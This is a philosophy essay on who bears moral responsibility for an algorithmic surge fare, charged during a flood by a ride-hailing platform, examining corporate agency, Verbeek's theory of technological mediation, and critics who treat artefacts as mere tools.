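The example supports the claim that a firm's judgement can differ from its members' judgements, but it does not clear the three managers. They agreed to the procedure, and each could have objected when they saw the result. List himself holds members responsible if they knowingly carried out the firm's action, authorised it or designed the organisation that produced it. But he argues that their shares may add up to less responsibility than we would assign to one person who had done the same thing.

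Other philosophers reject corporate agency altogether. In *Debunking Corporate Moral Responsibility*, Velasquez (2003) argues that individual members are always causally responsible for what a company does, and that the main argument for a separate corporate agent contains a mistake derived from the fallacy of division, which assumes that what is true of a whole is true of its parts. A crowd can fill a stadium although no single spectator does, but it doesn't follow that there is an additional spectator who fills it. He also objects that defenders of corporate agency misunderstand "as-if" intentions. We can usefully describe a chess program as if it wanted to protect its queen without believing that it wants anything, and perhaps the same is true of a company that "wants" market share. List would answer that our best theories of firms need such descriptions. That seems a fair reason to keep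 using them, but a weaker reason to resent a company in addition to its managers.

Bhargava and Velasquez (2019), in *Is Corporate Responsibility Relevant to Artificial Intelligence Responsibility?*, criticise the moral arguments for holding firms responsible. Pettit and List worry about a shortfall when the individuals' responsibility seems too small for the harm. Bhargava and Velasquez reply that a bad outcome doesn't create an amount of responsibility that somebody must bear. List accepts part of this, since he says a hurricane doesn't become responsible for its damage merely because no human is. Pettit also fears that if companies bear no responsibility, people will set up companies to do their dirty work. Bhargava and Velasquez answer that those people would be responsible for setting up a company with that aim. This does little to address the case of the ferry company, where nobody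 seems to have had such a plan.

Pettit's remaining, practical argument is that holding the whole company responsible gives shareholders a reason to keep a check on its managers. Critics object that penalties on a company can hurt innocent people and let the guilty individuals off. *The Phantom Menace of the Responsibility Deficit* grants for the sake of argument that corporations can bear moral responsibility, but maintains that we should not assign it to them, because doing so achieves nothing useful that we can't achieve otherwise and is incompatible with the basic values of a liberal society.

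In the surge case, the dispute matters more for blame than for accountability or repair. By the time the city council asks about the fare, every manager who worked on the multiplier may have left. The company still has the records, the contract with the rider and the $7, so it makes sense to demand an explanation and a refund from it even if it is not a moral agent. Blaming "the platform" is more controversial, and it should not stop anyone from asking which managers knew about the blank setting. The charge of laundering holds on either view because, as Rubel and colleagues point out, if a company's responsibility reduces to that of its members, then the members have laundered their agency.

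List also suggests that a group agent, such as a company, is a kind of artificial intelligence that runs on people instead of electronics, so if a company can be responsible, a sufficiently capable AI system could be too. Bhargava and Velasquez think the analogy fails because companies consist of people and act through them, while AI systems do not. The comparison strengthens the case for holding the company responsible for the $48 fare, because a rider can give the company reasons to change its policy, while a formula that only multiplies fares does not meet List's own conditions for being held responsible.

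List wants to prevent firms from escaping liability by claiming that "the algorithm did it". He would allow autonomous AI in high-stakes settings only if the system itself is fit to bear responsibility or its legal representatives take full responsibility for it. *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence and Liability*, a reply to List, argues that the demand for moral AI is too onerous and questions whether transferring liability fills a gap, unless there are already independent grounds for holding the group responsible. Such grounds exist for the surge fare, since the platform chose the formula and its limits.

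Automation may also change what kind of group a company is. The programme for the Institute for Ethics in AI's 2025 event, *Artificial Intelligence and Collective Agency*, began with a talk on whether a group of humans and AI systems can be blameworthy. If a platform replaced its whole pricing department with software, it might lose the ability to give reasons for its fares, and that ability is one of List's grounds for treating companies as responsible. The people who made the replacement would then have to answer for it.

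### The platform's defences

A platform accused of overcharging can offer a justification, which denies that the fare was wrong, or an excuse, which admits the fare was wrong but denies that the platform is fully to blame.

Taken literally, Kalanick's claim that the market sets the price means that the company did nothing. The claim is stronger as an excuse that the company had no real choice. A wheat farmer can say this, because nobody will buy her wheat above the going rate. But the drivers on the platform don't compete with each other on price, and the company's formula sets the fare based on the shortage. With the same shortage and a limit of 1.5, the fare would have been $30. The excuse has some force if a rival app was offering drivers $36 and would have hired them all away, but the company has to show that this was the case.

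The platform might add that its algorithm measured the shortage accurately, but a correct count of riders and drivers does not determine what the platform should charge them. Rubel and colleagues describe a similar defence by the Houston school district, which used software scores in dismissing teachers and argued that the software reliably measured students' progress. The software may have done so, but most studies find that teachers have only a marginal effect on the test scores it used.

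The platform's best defence is the justification that high prices draw out more drivers. If the rider would otherwise have been stranded, the surge may have helped her. But the platform needs evidence about this emergency. Nunan and Di Domenico say that surge pricing can create supply, but they present no data on the point. If the flood had closed the roads, a higher fare could not have brought drivers through. The managers would also have to show that a smaller increase would not have worked.

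Even if drivers would come out only for $36, that doesn't justify the whole fare. A fare of $41 would have covered the driver's $36 and the platform's usual $5. The need to attract drivers therefore justifies at most $21 of the extra $28, and the platform's additional $7 needs a separate defence. The platform might say that the higher fare discourages people whose trips can wait. That is plausible on an ordinary Friday, but in an emergency a wealthy rider with a trivial errand can outbid a poorer one who needs to get to a hospital. The platform also can't claim both that the market set the price and that it deserves credit for the drivers the price attracted.

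A platform that licensed its software from a vendor can plead ignorance because the vendor kept the formula secret. This excuse succeeds for faults that reasonable questions and tests would not have revealed, such as the double counting of riders. It fails for the missing cap, which the managers could have set without seeing the formula. List denies that unpredictability alone absolves operators, and Rubel and colleagues hold that pleading opacity can itself be a way of laundering agency. If the platform never asked the vendor what the software would do in a flood, it is responsible for not knowing.

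Finally, the platform can say that the rider agreed. This is a justification, because voluntary exchange is one sign of a fair price. But Nunan and Di Domenico explain that on this view both sides must be able to walk away, and neither may deceive or coerce the other. The platform did not cause the flood, but it knew, or should have known, that some of its customers had no other way home. By accepting, the rider showed that she preferred paying $48 to staying where she was. She might have accepted $480 too, so her agreement is poor evidence that the fare was fair.

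## Verbeek's view that technologies share in moral agency

The rider agreed to the $48 fare on a screen that showed one price and one button. Those who hold the developer or the firm responsible treat the screen as an instrument people used to carry out their decisions. Peter-Paul Verbeek thinks this description is incomplete because a technology in use also shapes what people notice and do, an influence he calls technological mediation. In his view, moral agency, the capacity for moral decisions and actions, belongs to people and things in combination, although he denies that the things can be blamed.

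### Ihde, Akrich and Latour

Verbeek (2006) argues in *Materializing Morality* that a product can change how its users live in ways that matter morally, even if it has a good purpose and works safely, the two standards by which people commonly judge products. To describe these changes, he combines earlier work on perception with work on action.

The work on perception comes from the American philosopher Don Ihde, who holds that an instrument amplifies some aspects of the world and reduces others. An infrared camera hides most of the features of a tree that the naked eye can see, but it shows whether the tree is healthy. Ihde also distinguishes instruments people look through, such as glasses, from instruments they read, such as thermometers. A thermometer gives a number that the reader has to interpret, rather than a sensation of heat or cold.

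To explain how technologies shape action, Verbeek draws on Madeleine Akrich and Bruno Latour, who compared artefacts to plays and films because an artefact's design contains a script for its user. A speed bump has the script "slow down when you approach me". This script is figurative, because a bump slows drivers by being able to damage their shock absorbers, whereas a road sign slows them through its meaning. In Latour's terms, people have delegated to the bump the job of preventing speeding.

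Latour also thinks that people's aims can change when they start using a device. He says that every person and thing has a "programme of action", and that when two of them combine, their programmes are translated into a new one. Verbeek's example is someone who wants to prepare meals quickly and starts using a microwave oven, which heats food quickly. That person may end up regularly eating instant meals alone, although this was neither their aim nor the oven's function.

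Verbeek arranges these concepts in two parallel sets:

| | Perception | Action |
|---|---|---|
| What the technology contributes | Technological intentionality: it directs attention | Script: it prescribes conduct |
| What happens to the user | Transformation of perception | Translation of action |
| How this works | Amplifies some aspects of the world, reduces others | Invites some actions, inhibits others |
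| Examples | Ultrasound presents a fetus in terms of health and disease | A speed bump invites slow driving; a revolving door inhibits entry by wheelchair |

The terms delegation and multistability apply to both columns. Delegation means deliberately building such an influence into a product. Multistability, Ihde's term, means that a technology has no fixed identity apart from how people use it. According to Verbeek, inventors developed the telephone and the typewriter as aids for people who were hard of hearing or blind. The telephone could change how people keep up long-distance friendships only because they came to use it for something else.

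### Effects that nobody planned

Verbeek's main example of moral influence, in *Morality in Design* (2008), is the ultrasound scan in pregnancy. He describes how the scan shows the fetus apart from the woman's body, which makes it easier to think of the fetus as a separate being and make decisions about it. The scan also lets doctors measure the fold at the back of the neck, whose thickness indicates the risk of Down's syndrome. Down's syndrome used to be a matter of fate, but now it looks preventable, and the parents have to decide what to do. The scan forces nobody to have an abortion, and it may discourage some parents from having one by strengthening their bond with the child. But even parents who decline the scan have made a choice that earlier generations never faced.

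Nobody developed ultrasound to change decisions about abortion. Verbeek therefore traces mediation to three sources. Designers build scripts into products, users interpret the products and adapt them to their own purposes, and the technology itself can have effects that neither group intended. He criticises Akrich and Latour for writing as if scripts came from designers alone.

Energy-saving light bulbs show what users can contribute. Because the bulbs were cheap to run, people lit gardens and house fronts they had previously left dark, and electricity consumption went up. The revolving door is an example of the third source. It keeps draughts out of a building, as its designers intended, but it also keeps out people in wheelchairs, even when everyone uses it correctly.

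Verbeek's third source accounts for harms that nobody intended, but it does not excuse people who should have foreseen them. A designer who had imagined a wheelchair user arriving at the revolving door, for example, would have seen the problem.

### From influence to moral agency

Verbeek developed the theory in two books. *What Things Do* (2005) describes how artefacts shape people's existence and experience. *Moralizing Technology* (2011) goes further and locates morality in the interaction between people and machines. In *Confronting the Moral Dimensions of Technology Through Mediation Theory*, an introduction to a symposium on the second book, Selinger calls that book the logical sequel to the first and says it adds to the earlier theory without significantly revising it.

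*Morality in Design*, which appeared between the two books, sets out the argument that connects them. Philosophers usually require a moral agent to have intentions and some freedom to act on them. Verbeek accepts that artefacts are not conscious and cannot act deliberately. But the Latin *intendere* means "to direct", and artefacts direct people's attention and actions. As the revolving door shows, we cannot trace all of this direction back to the intentions of designers and users. He concludes that intentions are usually a joint product of people and artefacts. For example, parents make their own decision after a scan, but the scan helped to determine what they were deciding about.

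Verbeek illustrates the point with the American argument over guns. Opponents of easy access to guns say that guns kill people, and the National Rifle Association replies that people kill people. Verbeek agrees that nobody would hold a gun responsible for a shooting, but he thinks the opponents have a point, because fewer fights would end in murder in a society without guns. A gun turns the person holding it into a potential killer and the other person into a potential victim. He therefore locates agency in the combination of person and gun when someone is shot, and adds that this does not diminish human responsibility.

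The example shows that the gun makes a moral difference, which few people would deny, but it is less clear why we should describe that difference as a share in agency. In Selinger's symposium, Ibo van de Poel points out that laws and social structures also shape what people do, and that we can call them good or bad without regarding them as moral agents. He adds that even if the combination of person and gun is an agent, it doesn't follow that the gun has any agency of its own, just as a person's ability to think doesn't mean that their leg can think.

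Verbeek replied that a thing can share in moral agency without being a moral agent. This avoids the absurd conclusion but makes the claim more modest. If the gun's "share" amounts to its influence on what the person perceives and does, van de Poel could accept nearly everything in the theory except the word "agency". Verbeek keeps the word because he thinks people who reserve morality for humans tend to overlook what their artefacts do, and so fail to take charge of it.

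### What Verbeek infers about responsibility

While Verbeek was writing *Moralizing Technology*, someone asked him at least once a month whether he thought we should blame cars for traffic accidents. He answers in a chapter of *The Moral Status of Technical Artefacts*, a 2014 volume he edited with Kroes. Two other contributors, Christian Illies and Anthonie Meijers, argue that his theory would make a murderer's pistol blameworthy along with the murderer. Verbeek replies that people and artefacts contribute to an action in different ways, and that recognising a pistol's influence does not mean we can blame it. He wants to give up the strict separation of people from things while keeping the distinction between them.

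In the same volume, the anthropologist Allan Hanson goes further than Verbeek. He argues that the doer of a deed consists of everything needed to accomplish it, and that all of those elements share moral as well as causal responsibility. The app would then bear some of the responsibility for the $48 fare, whereas on Verbeek's view it influenced the outcome but only people can be held responsible for it.

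Verbeek has not always been clear about who bears moral responsibility. Van de Poel quotes him as saying, on the same page of *Moralizing Technology*, both that technologies cannot bear moral responsibility themselves and that the "amalgam of humans and technologies" does. These statements are hard to reconcile if the amalgam is a separate party that we could hold responsible. They fit together better if he means that people are responsible for actions that they would not have performed, or would not have had to consider, without the technology. His 2014 chapter supports that reading. Arzroomchilar and Novotný (2018) are less charitable, and argue in *Verbeek on the Moral Agency of Artifacts* that a theory in which people and things constitute each other cannot give people a special status.

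Critics such as Martin Peterson and Andreas Spahn worry that talk of moral agency in things would undermine human responsibility. In *Can there be ethics in things?*, Verbeek argues that it strengthens human responsibility by showing people more of what they can design and use responsibly. He concludes that a technology can enlarge what people are responsible for, as ultrasound did when it made the birth of a child with a congenital condition something parents could be asked to justify. He also concludes that once designers know their products will shape people's conduct, they have a duty to consider how.

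Neither conclusion settles how much responsibility each person bears for a particular outcome. *From Assigning to Designing Technological Agency*, a response to Verbeek's work, raises the pressing question of how we should assign responsibility to people when artefacts mediate the results of their actions. In *Technological delegation*, Waelbers argues that because mediated outcomes are often unforeseen and unintended, we can no longer simply apply the traditional models of moral responsibility.

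Pricing raises a further difficulty, because Verbeek's three sources of mediation do not include the deployer separately. The managers who left the multiplier uncapped were not users in the way the rider was, and if they licensed the software from a vendor, they did not design it either. We could count them as designers, since they chose the settings that determined what she saw. Verbeek also mentions the responsible "implementation" of technology alongside its design and use, which would cover their decision. But his examples are mostly doors, scanners and household goods, whose makers have little to do with them after the sale, while a platform can change its screen every day.

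### Freedom under mediation

If technologies shape people's choices, those choices may not be free enough for anyone to be responsible for them. Verbeek replies that we should not define freedom as the absence of outside influence, because by that standard hardly anyone would ever act freely. A driver whose car has no speed limiter is still influenced by a powerful engine and by wide roads with gentle bends, which encourage speeding.

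He defines freedom instead as a person's ability to relate to what determines him or her. In the Kroes and Verbeek volume, he connects this with Isaiah Berlin's concept of positive freedom, the capability to act rather than merely the absence of interference. People become freer by learning how a technology affects them and helping to shape that effect. Parents who understand before the scan that it may confront them with a decision can ask themselves whether they want to face that decision.

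One of Verbeek's medical cases shows how demanding it can be to take a position on a technology's influence. Doctors treated a Dutch patient with Parkinson's disease by implanting an electrode in his brain. His symptoms improved markedly, but he became uninhibited, spent too much money and got involved in affairs, without really being aware that he had changed. He realised it only when the doctors switched the device off, which left him bedridden again. In that state he chose to enter a psychiatric hospital, where he could have the device on and be protected from its effects on his behaviour. Verbeek uses the case to show that some intentions come from a person and a device together. It also suggests that people may need a break from an influence before they can take a position on it.

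Under Verbeek's definition, people can be more or less free, depending partly on how much of a technology's influence they can detect. The rider can't take a position on a multiplier that the app doesn't show her. A company that hides how its screen works therefore seems to reduce its customers' freedom in this sense, and so seems to have a weaker case for holding them to what they accepted.

### What the surge-fare screen does

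The rider reads the fare screen much as she would a thermometer. The screen amplifies the price and the fact that a car is available. It reduces almost everything that would help her interpret the price, including the usual $20 fare, the multiplier of 2.4 and the $12 that goes to the platform. Most people know from experience what a temperature of 35 degrees means, but a rider who seldom takes this trip lacks the experience to judge its fare. She also can't see the people who decided against a ride because of the price.

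The screen invites a quick tap on "accept" and inhibits most of what people do when they negotiate face to face, such as asking for reasons or haggling. The app also has a less obvious effect, which Latour calls translation. The rider wants to get home safely, but because the app gives cars to people who accept the current fare, she ends up competing for a car with people who can't afford $48. She may never have meant to do that, and might have let someone more desperate go first if they had been queuing together.

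How far this influence reduces her responsibility depends on its strength and on whether she can see it. Verbeek (2013), in *Technology design as experimental ethics*, adopts a classification along these lines from the design researcher Nynke Tromp:

| | Visible | Hidden |
|---|---|---|
| **Strong** | Coercive: a speed bump | Decisive: a tall building without a lift, where people have to take the stairs |
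| **Weak** | Persuasive: a beep that reminds a driver to wear a seat belt | Seductive: a coffee machine in a hallway, where colleagues start to chat |

The older Uber screen that made riders acknowledge the multiplier was closer to the seat-belt reminder. Riders could ignore the warning, but they knew it was there and what it concerned. The invented app's lack of any way to report an emergency is more like the missing lift. It rules out an option completely, and many riders won't notice because nothing on the screen suggests the option could have existed. We can reasonably expect a rider to think about a warning she has read, but it would be unfair to expect her to object to the absence of a feature she has never seen.

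The same screen can also have different effects in different circumstances, as the concept of multistability predicts. On a dry Friday night, "$48" may persuade someone to have another drink and wait. During a flood, with the buses cancelled, the same screen comes closer to forcing them to pay, although the developers haven't changed it.

It could have effects that nobody designed. Riders who have learned to fear surges might request cars earlier than they need them, which would raise the number of people waiting and push the multiplier up for everyone. In a flood, the residents with the least money might be the last to leave. The first effect would come from users, like the bulbs in the gardens. The second requires no unusual behaviour, because it follows from rationing cars by price when people have unequal incomes. The platform could therefore have predicted it without any experience of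 floods, just as the makers of the revolving door could have thought of wheelchairs.

### What designers should do

Verbeek regards design as a moral activity, or "ethics by other means", because products influence people whether or not their makers intend it. In *Welcome to week 3*, part of an online course from the University of Twente, he asks designers at least to anticipate undesirable effects. More ambitiously, they can evaluate the effects they expect and, beyond that, build in effects they consider good.

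All of this depends on what he calls a mediation analysis, in which designers try to work out how a product will influence people once it is in use. His 2013 essay suggests they ask whether an influence acts on people physically, through information, or by altering their surroundings. They can also ask whether it is strong or weak, whether it is visible or hidden, and whether it changes what individuals do or the habits of a whole group. For the surge screen, the designers might start by noting that riders will see a number without a scale, and then ask what happens when someone has to act on it in a hurry.

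Verbeek's favourite example of designing a good influence into products comes from Eternally Yours, a group of Dutch industrial designers. They thought that people throw away many products long before the products wear out, because they have lost interest in them. One designer, Sigrid Smits, stitched a pattern into a couch's velour that was invisible at first and appeared gradually as the fabric wore. Another, Sven Adolph, made a heater with ceramic shells that people have to arrange around the heating element, which involves them in its working as a campfire would. Both products were meant to encourage their owners to keep them, but Verbeek does not report how long people did, so we can't tell from these examples whether the designs worked.

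The platform's designers could use the same approach. If they showed the usual $20 fare next to the $48, the rider would have the comparison she lacks. They could also ask whether the trip is urgent, but that would encourage people to lie, and drivers might start avoiding passengers who said yes. Verbeek expects such trade-offs and says they need a separate moral decision.

Designers working alone will imagine some users more easily than others. For a more systematic method, Verbeek turns to constructive technology assessment, which brings together users, companies, pressure groups and designers to discuss a product's design and try to agree on changes while it is still in development. He thinks this method concentrates on how people shape a technology and neglects how the technology will later shape people, so he wants the participants to carry out the mediation analysis together. *The moral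 relevance of technological artifacts* (Verbeek, 2009) likewise combines mediation analysis with stakeholder analysis.

Such a meeting would partly make up for what designers don't know about how their products will be used. A driver could tell the surge team what he would do in a flood if the fare were capped. Someone who plans evacuations could point out that people without much money often have no car either. Verbeek admits that even this will not reveal every effect. Ihde, whose concept of multistability implies that people will keep finding unexpected uses for things, doubts that anyone can design morality into them with much success. Verbeek replied in Selinger's symposium that designers can still make an educated guess and have a moral responsibility to do so. This standard seems fair, since designers must make a serious attempt at foresight but aren't considered negligent for every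 effect they fail to foresee.

### The charges of lost freedom and technocracy

Building moral aims into products was controversial in the Netherlands before Verbeek took it up. His former teacher Hans Achterhuis proposed that people should spend less time moralising at each other and more time "moralising" their devices. A society could install water-saving shower heads, for example, instead of telling people not to take long showers. Critics objected that this would deprive people of freedom and dignity, and that actions induced by a device have no moral worth. They also feared a technocracy in which engineers would settle questions that belong to democratic politics.

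In reply to the first objection, Verbeek points out that laws restrict freedom too. Few people feel that the law against murder insults their dignity, so he sees no reason to object to a speed bump on a street where children play. Technologies can also influence people without forcing them, as the couch does. And since technologies will affect people's behaviour anyway, he thinks it is better to give that influence a desirable form.

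The comparison with law is weaker when someone has a good reason for an exception. A driver who speeds because his passenger is bleeding can explain this to a court, but a speed bump will damage his car either way. The app likewise charges a rider going to a hospital the same $48 as someone going to a party. Designers who replace a rule with a device therefore have an extra duty to provide for exceptions. This duty is close to Kirsten Martin's demand that somebody be able to notice and correct mistakes.

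Verbeek takes the charge of technocracy more seriously. He concedes that product design, unlike lawmaking, is not democratic. But he argues that refusing to discuss the influence of technology would leave that influence entirely to designers, which would be the real technocracy. He proposes making the design process more democratic, for example through constructive technology assessment. In *Morality in Design* he adds that designers' decisions should be subject to public decision-making because they have public consequences.

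Verbeek is right that silence favours the designers, but a meeting of stakeholders is very different from a legislature. Somebody has to choose who attends, and the participants may not agree. A cap on the surge multiplier would save riders money at the expense of drivers and the platform. If riders and drivers can't agree on a cap, the platform will probably decide itself. It should then take responsibility for that decision and not present it as the outcome of a consultation.

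### Software that acts on people

Many of Verbeek's examples are things that people pick up and use, but he thinks some newer technologies work differently. In the Kroes and Verbeek volume, he describes a "persuasive mirror", a screen with a camera that shows people how they will look in future if they don't change their habits. He says a device like this induces intentions in people, whereas a pair of glasses only mediates the intentions they already have. Pricing software can do either. A screen that lists the fare for a trip the rider has already decided on mediates her choice, but a message that fares will double in ten minutes may give her a new intention to travel.

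Arzroomchilar and Novotný object that the theory does not distinguish simple artefacts from sophisticated ones. They think a self-driving car, which has to react to new situations, is a more plausible candidate for moral agency than a knife, though they don't think today's machines qualify. By their reasoning, the surge formula would be little more plausible than the knife, and a pricing system that learns would be somewhat more plausible than the formula.

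Even if a learning system is no more of an agent than the formula, it makes the designers' duty harder to fulfil. It can start to influence people in new ways after the designers have finished their analysis. It might, for instance, learn to give riders less time to decide because they then accept higher fares. A revolving door that excludes wheelchairs, by contrast, will exclude them in the same way ten years later, so one careful look at the plans would be enough to find the problem.

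In his 2013 essay, Verbeek argues that ethics should "accompany" a technology throughout its development, implementation and use. This is a better model for such cases than a single assessment before launch. Once a platform is running a pricing system, the developer may no longer have access to the data, but the platform can see which riders give up, how quickly the others accept and what happens to fares when it rains. So although Verbeek addressed his theory mainly to designers, it also implies that the deployer has a duty to keep watching how its software affects people, and to change it when the effects are bad.

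## The view that technologies are tools and only people are responsible

Verbeek gives duties to designers and platforms but none to their products. Peterson and Spahn (2010), in *Can Technological Artefacts Be Moral Agents?*, think nothing is gained by saying that products share in moral agency. In their view artefacts are tools, and only people can be moral agents or bear responsibility. They begin with the suicide attack that killed 39 people in the Moscow metro in March 2010. People may disagree about how much responsibility belongs to the bombers and how much to those who helped them, and a few might include Alfred Nobel, who invented a chemical used in many bombs. But Peterson and Spahn say it would be absurd to hold the bomb responsible.

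### Three premises and a conclusion

Verbeek did not set out his reasoning as a formal argument, so Peterson and Spahn reconstruct one from his writings:

1. Technologies actively help to shape how people live, including what they perceive and do.
2. People and technologies no longer exist separately.
3. Technologies have intentionality.
4. Therefore, moral agency is distributed over people and technological artefacts.

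They reject all three premises. On the first, they accept that technologies influence people, often in ways that are hard to foresee, but deny that this makes technologies active. The active party is whoever decided to make or sell the product. On this account, whatever the surge formula did to the rider, the platform did by using the formula.

The second premise, that people and technologies lack a separate existence, is false if taken literally, since solar-powered satellites would still exist decades after the last human had died. It might mean that a technology includes people's knowledge of how to use it, which would die with them. But people's knowledge of Saturn would die with them too, and nobody denies that Saturn exists separately from people. The most promising reading is that technologies help to determine what counts as a person or a thing, as when an ultrasound scan presents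 a fetus as a patient. Peterson and Spahn reply that this confuses the origin of a belief with its justification. Many people's moral beliefs depend partly on what the Pope says, but those people and the Pope still exist separately.

Peterson and Spahn find the third premise the least plausible. Verbeek had borrowed Ihde's example of writing tools: a fountain pen slows writers down and so gives them time to think about each sentence, while a word processor encourages them to rewrite. Peterson and Spahn agree that the tools have these effects, but they argue that a man-made path through an Alpine valley also steers the people who walk on it without having any intentions.

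Their own position, the Weak Neutrality Thesis, is that artefacts are never moral agents or responsible for their effects, but can affect the moral evaluation of what people do. The strong version, which they reject, denies that artefacts can affect this evaluation. They imagine a terrorist who presses a button on a suitcase, intending to set off an atomic bomb. Ten million people die if the suitcase contains the bomb, but if it is empty, nobody is hurt and pressing the button may not have been wrong.

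Many readers will think the terrorist with the empty suitcase is just as much to blame as the other one. The example therefore shows that an artefact can change whether an act is wrong, but not that it can change how much the person is to blame. Similarly, if two managers each launch a surge multiplier without checking whether it has a cap, and only one of them has a cap, the other will overcharge people in a flood, although both managers were equally careless.

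### How much of Verbeek's view survives

The path example is a good answer to anyone who infers that an artefact has intentions because it has influence. Peterson repeated the objection in Selinger's symposium using the Matterhorn, a mountain that gives climbers experiences they could not have without it. He grants that people make artefacts on purpose and don't make mountains, but points out that Verbeek's definition of technological intentionality does not mention this difference. He also complains that Verbeek changes the meaning of "freedom" and "intentionality" until artefacts can have a part in them, and compares the result to Orwell's Newspeak.

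Verbeek answered that his concept of freedom builds on older ones, and that developing concepts is what philosophers do. On intentionality, he said he had claimed only that technologies help shape people's moral intentions by affecting how people perceive the world. This is much weaker than the claim that a pen or a path intends something, and the example of the path does not refute it. In a later chapter, Verbeek complains that critics keep overlooking his distinction between sharing in moral agency and being a moral agent. But Peterson and Spahn had some basis for attributing the stronger claim to him, since they quote his own statements that technologies "have an intentionality" and that moral agency is distributed over artefacts as well as humans.

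The distinction between a belief's origin and its justification is useful in the surge case. If the fare screen leads a rider to think that $48 is normal, that explains her belief without making the fare fair. But the distinction does not cover part of what Verbeek says about ultrasound, because the decision that the scan forces on parents changes their situation as well as their beliefs.

Verbeek's best answer to the Matterhorn example is his passing remark that recognising a technology's moral role allows designers to give it an "intentional future". The platform could change its fare screen tonight, whereas nobody can redesign the Matterhorn's north face, and this gives people a reason to study the influence of artefacts more closely than that of mountains. But the difference is in what people can do, so it fits Peterson and Spahn's view of responsibility just as well.

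Verbeek also claims that agency belongs to the combination of a person and a thing. Peterson objects that when someone fires a gun, this seems to produce two agents, the person and the person-with-gun. Heersmink (2016), in *Distributed Cognition and Distributed Morality*, defends a limited version of the claim, in which some combinations are agents but the artefacts in them are not. He requires the person to use the artefact so fluently that it becomes part of how they think and act, as a blind man uses a cane, or a man with Alzheimer's disease uses a notebook in which he has written what he needs to remember. He warns that without some such test there would be "moral bloat", with agency spreading to far too many objects. He doubts that parents looking at a scan pass the test, because the information flows only one way. The rider and her fare screen would fail for the same reason.

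Even when a person and a technology together form an agent, Heersmink holds only the person in control responsible. Hanson, who thinks the whole combination shares responsibility, had argued that we already punish such combinations, for instance by suspending a reckless driver's licence, which separates the driver from the car. Heersmink replies that only the driver minds the suspension.

### Responsibility for other people's options

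Several philosophers agree that artefacts are not agents but think that calling them tools leaves too much out. Illies and Meijers suggest looking at a person's "action scheme", the actions open to that person in a situation and how attractive each one is. A new artefact adds options and makes existing ones more or less attractive. Whoever chooses among the options is responsible for the choice, while the designers and others who helped create the artefact have a "second-order responsibility" for how they changed the options. For example, a designer could stop energy-saving bulbs from burning all night by making them switch off when nobody is in the room, which removes the option of leaving them on.

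Pols's *How artefacts influence our actions* likewise distinguishes the options an artefact gives people from its effect on how likely they are to take them, and treats the two as closely related. In the surge case, displaying the usual $20 fare would make waiting more attractive without changing the rider's options, while a button for reporting an emergency would add an option. Illies and Meijers would have us correct the software in ways like these and ask its makers why they had left the rider so little choice.

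Peterson and Spahn object that an option nobody takes can't improve a situation. If engineers invented a source of safe, clean energy that we knew nobody would ever use, Illies and Meijers would seem committed to saying that things had got better. Peterson and Spahn also think it is a category mistake to call a set of options morally good or bad, because only actions can be either. Finally, they say the theory fails to distinguish artefacts from nature, since a storm or a new volcanic island also changes what a sailor can do.

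Accused of a category mistake, Illies and Meijers reply that moral philosophers also assess motives and character traits. They give the example of someone in a trolley car with failing brakes who can choose only which people to kill. It seems natural to say that her situation is worse than one in which she could also avoid killing anyone. On storms, they answer that responsibility is in question only if a change in someone's options is directly or indirectly connected with an intentional action. This reply seems sufficient, because the theory is meant to identify who is responsible for a change, and nobody is responsible for a storm.

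The objection about unused options is harder to dismiss, but it concerns how good a situation is. An option can affect who is responsible even if no one uses it. Suppose the app let drivers lower the fare and none of them ever did. The rider would still pay $48 and be no better off, but each driver would be responsible for charging her that much. He is not responsible for the charge when the app fixes the price.

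### Moral entities and moral factors

Johnson (2006), in *Computer systems*, tests computers against the standard philosophical account of action, which she breaks into five conditions. An agent has internal mental states, including beliefs, desires and an intention to act. The agent's body moves, and the mental states cause the movement. The movement affects the world, and the effect falls on someone who can be harmed or helped.

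Johnson thinks computers meet all of these except the first. The surge software's internal calculations cause a number to appear on a screen, and that number costs the rider an extra $28. But the software has no mental states, and even if we called its internal states mental, it would have no intention to act, which in her view can arise only from an agent's freedom.

She also thinks morality applies to more than the people who use computers. Unlike a flood, the surge formula has a purpose, which its designers gave it and which it serves even in their absence. She calls this the intentionality of the artefact and insists that it depends on human intentions. When people act with an artefact, the designer, the artefact and the user all contribute to the action, and Johnson wants us to evaluate all three. For the surge fare, that means criticising the formula as unfit for emergencies, without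 blaming it, and then asking what the engineers and managers intended when they built it and put it to use.

In *From Moral Agents to Moral Factors*, Brey (2014) wants to reserve the term "moral agent" for beings that can reason about right and wrong, that others expect to behave morally, and that are responsible for what they do. He uses "moral factor" for any person or thing that helps bring about a morally significant action or outcome. A factor is positive or negative relative to some moral principle, and it is intentional if someone meant it to have that effect and accidental otherwise. A speed bump is an intentional factor because it was put there to slow drivers down, while a pothole that slows them down is an accidental one.

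The uncapped multiplier is a negative factor, presumably an accidental one, when judged by the principle that people should be able to get away from danger, but a positive and intentional factor when judged by the aim of having enough drivers on the road. Even if the negative effect was accidental, the managers may be at fault for negligently failing to foresee it.

Brey places such factors under what he calls structural ethics, which examines whole networks of people and things and how to rearrange them. Individual ethics deals with people, mostly by appealing to them to change their conduct. He separates the two on practical grounds, since people can argue with a police officer but can only build, alter or remove a speed bump. For the surge fare, structural ethics would involve redesigning the formula, the screen and the procedure for emergencies. The same analysis would show what each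 engineer and manager contributed, and Brey would hold only those people responsible.

### Accountable but not responsible

Luciano Floridi and Jeff Sanders went further in 2004 and called some software a moral agent in its own right. In *Moral agency without responsibility?*, Fritz, Brandt and colleagues say this proposal arose from two dissatisfactions with conventional ethics. The first is that if only humans can be moral agents, they carry a disproportionate burden of responsibility for what computers do. The second is that judging actions by their intentions helps little when nobody can fully foresee the effects of a system that learns.

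Floridi and Sanders therefore leave mental states out of the definition. A system is an agent if it is interactive, autonomous and adaptive, meaning roughly that it responds to input, works without someone directing each step, and can change how it responds. It is a moral agent if its actions have morally good or bad consequences. Fritz and colleagues illustrate this with a program that sorts job applications and discriminates against women. Floridi and Sanders would call the program a moral agent but would not hold it responsible for the discrimination, because they think responsibility requires intentions. They would call it "accountable" instead, and sanction it by modifying it, disconnecting it from the network or deleting it.

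Whether something counts as an agent also depends on the "level of abstraction", meaning which of its features the observer takes into account. The recruitment program looks like an agent to someone who sees only the applications going in and the ratings coming out. The surge formula might likewise look like an agent to a rider who sees only fares rising and falling, although an engineer who can read the rule knows that it never adapts. It would be odd if a platform could turn a formula into a moral agent by hiding the code. Floridi and Sanders can answer that the right level depends on the purpose of the inquiry. The engineer's level is better for finding out who should have capped the fare.

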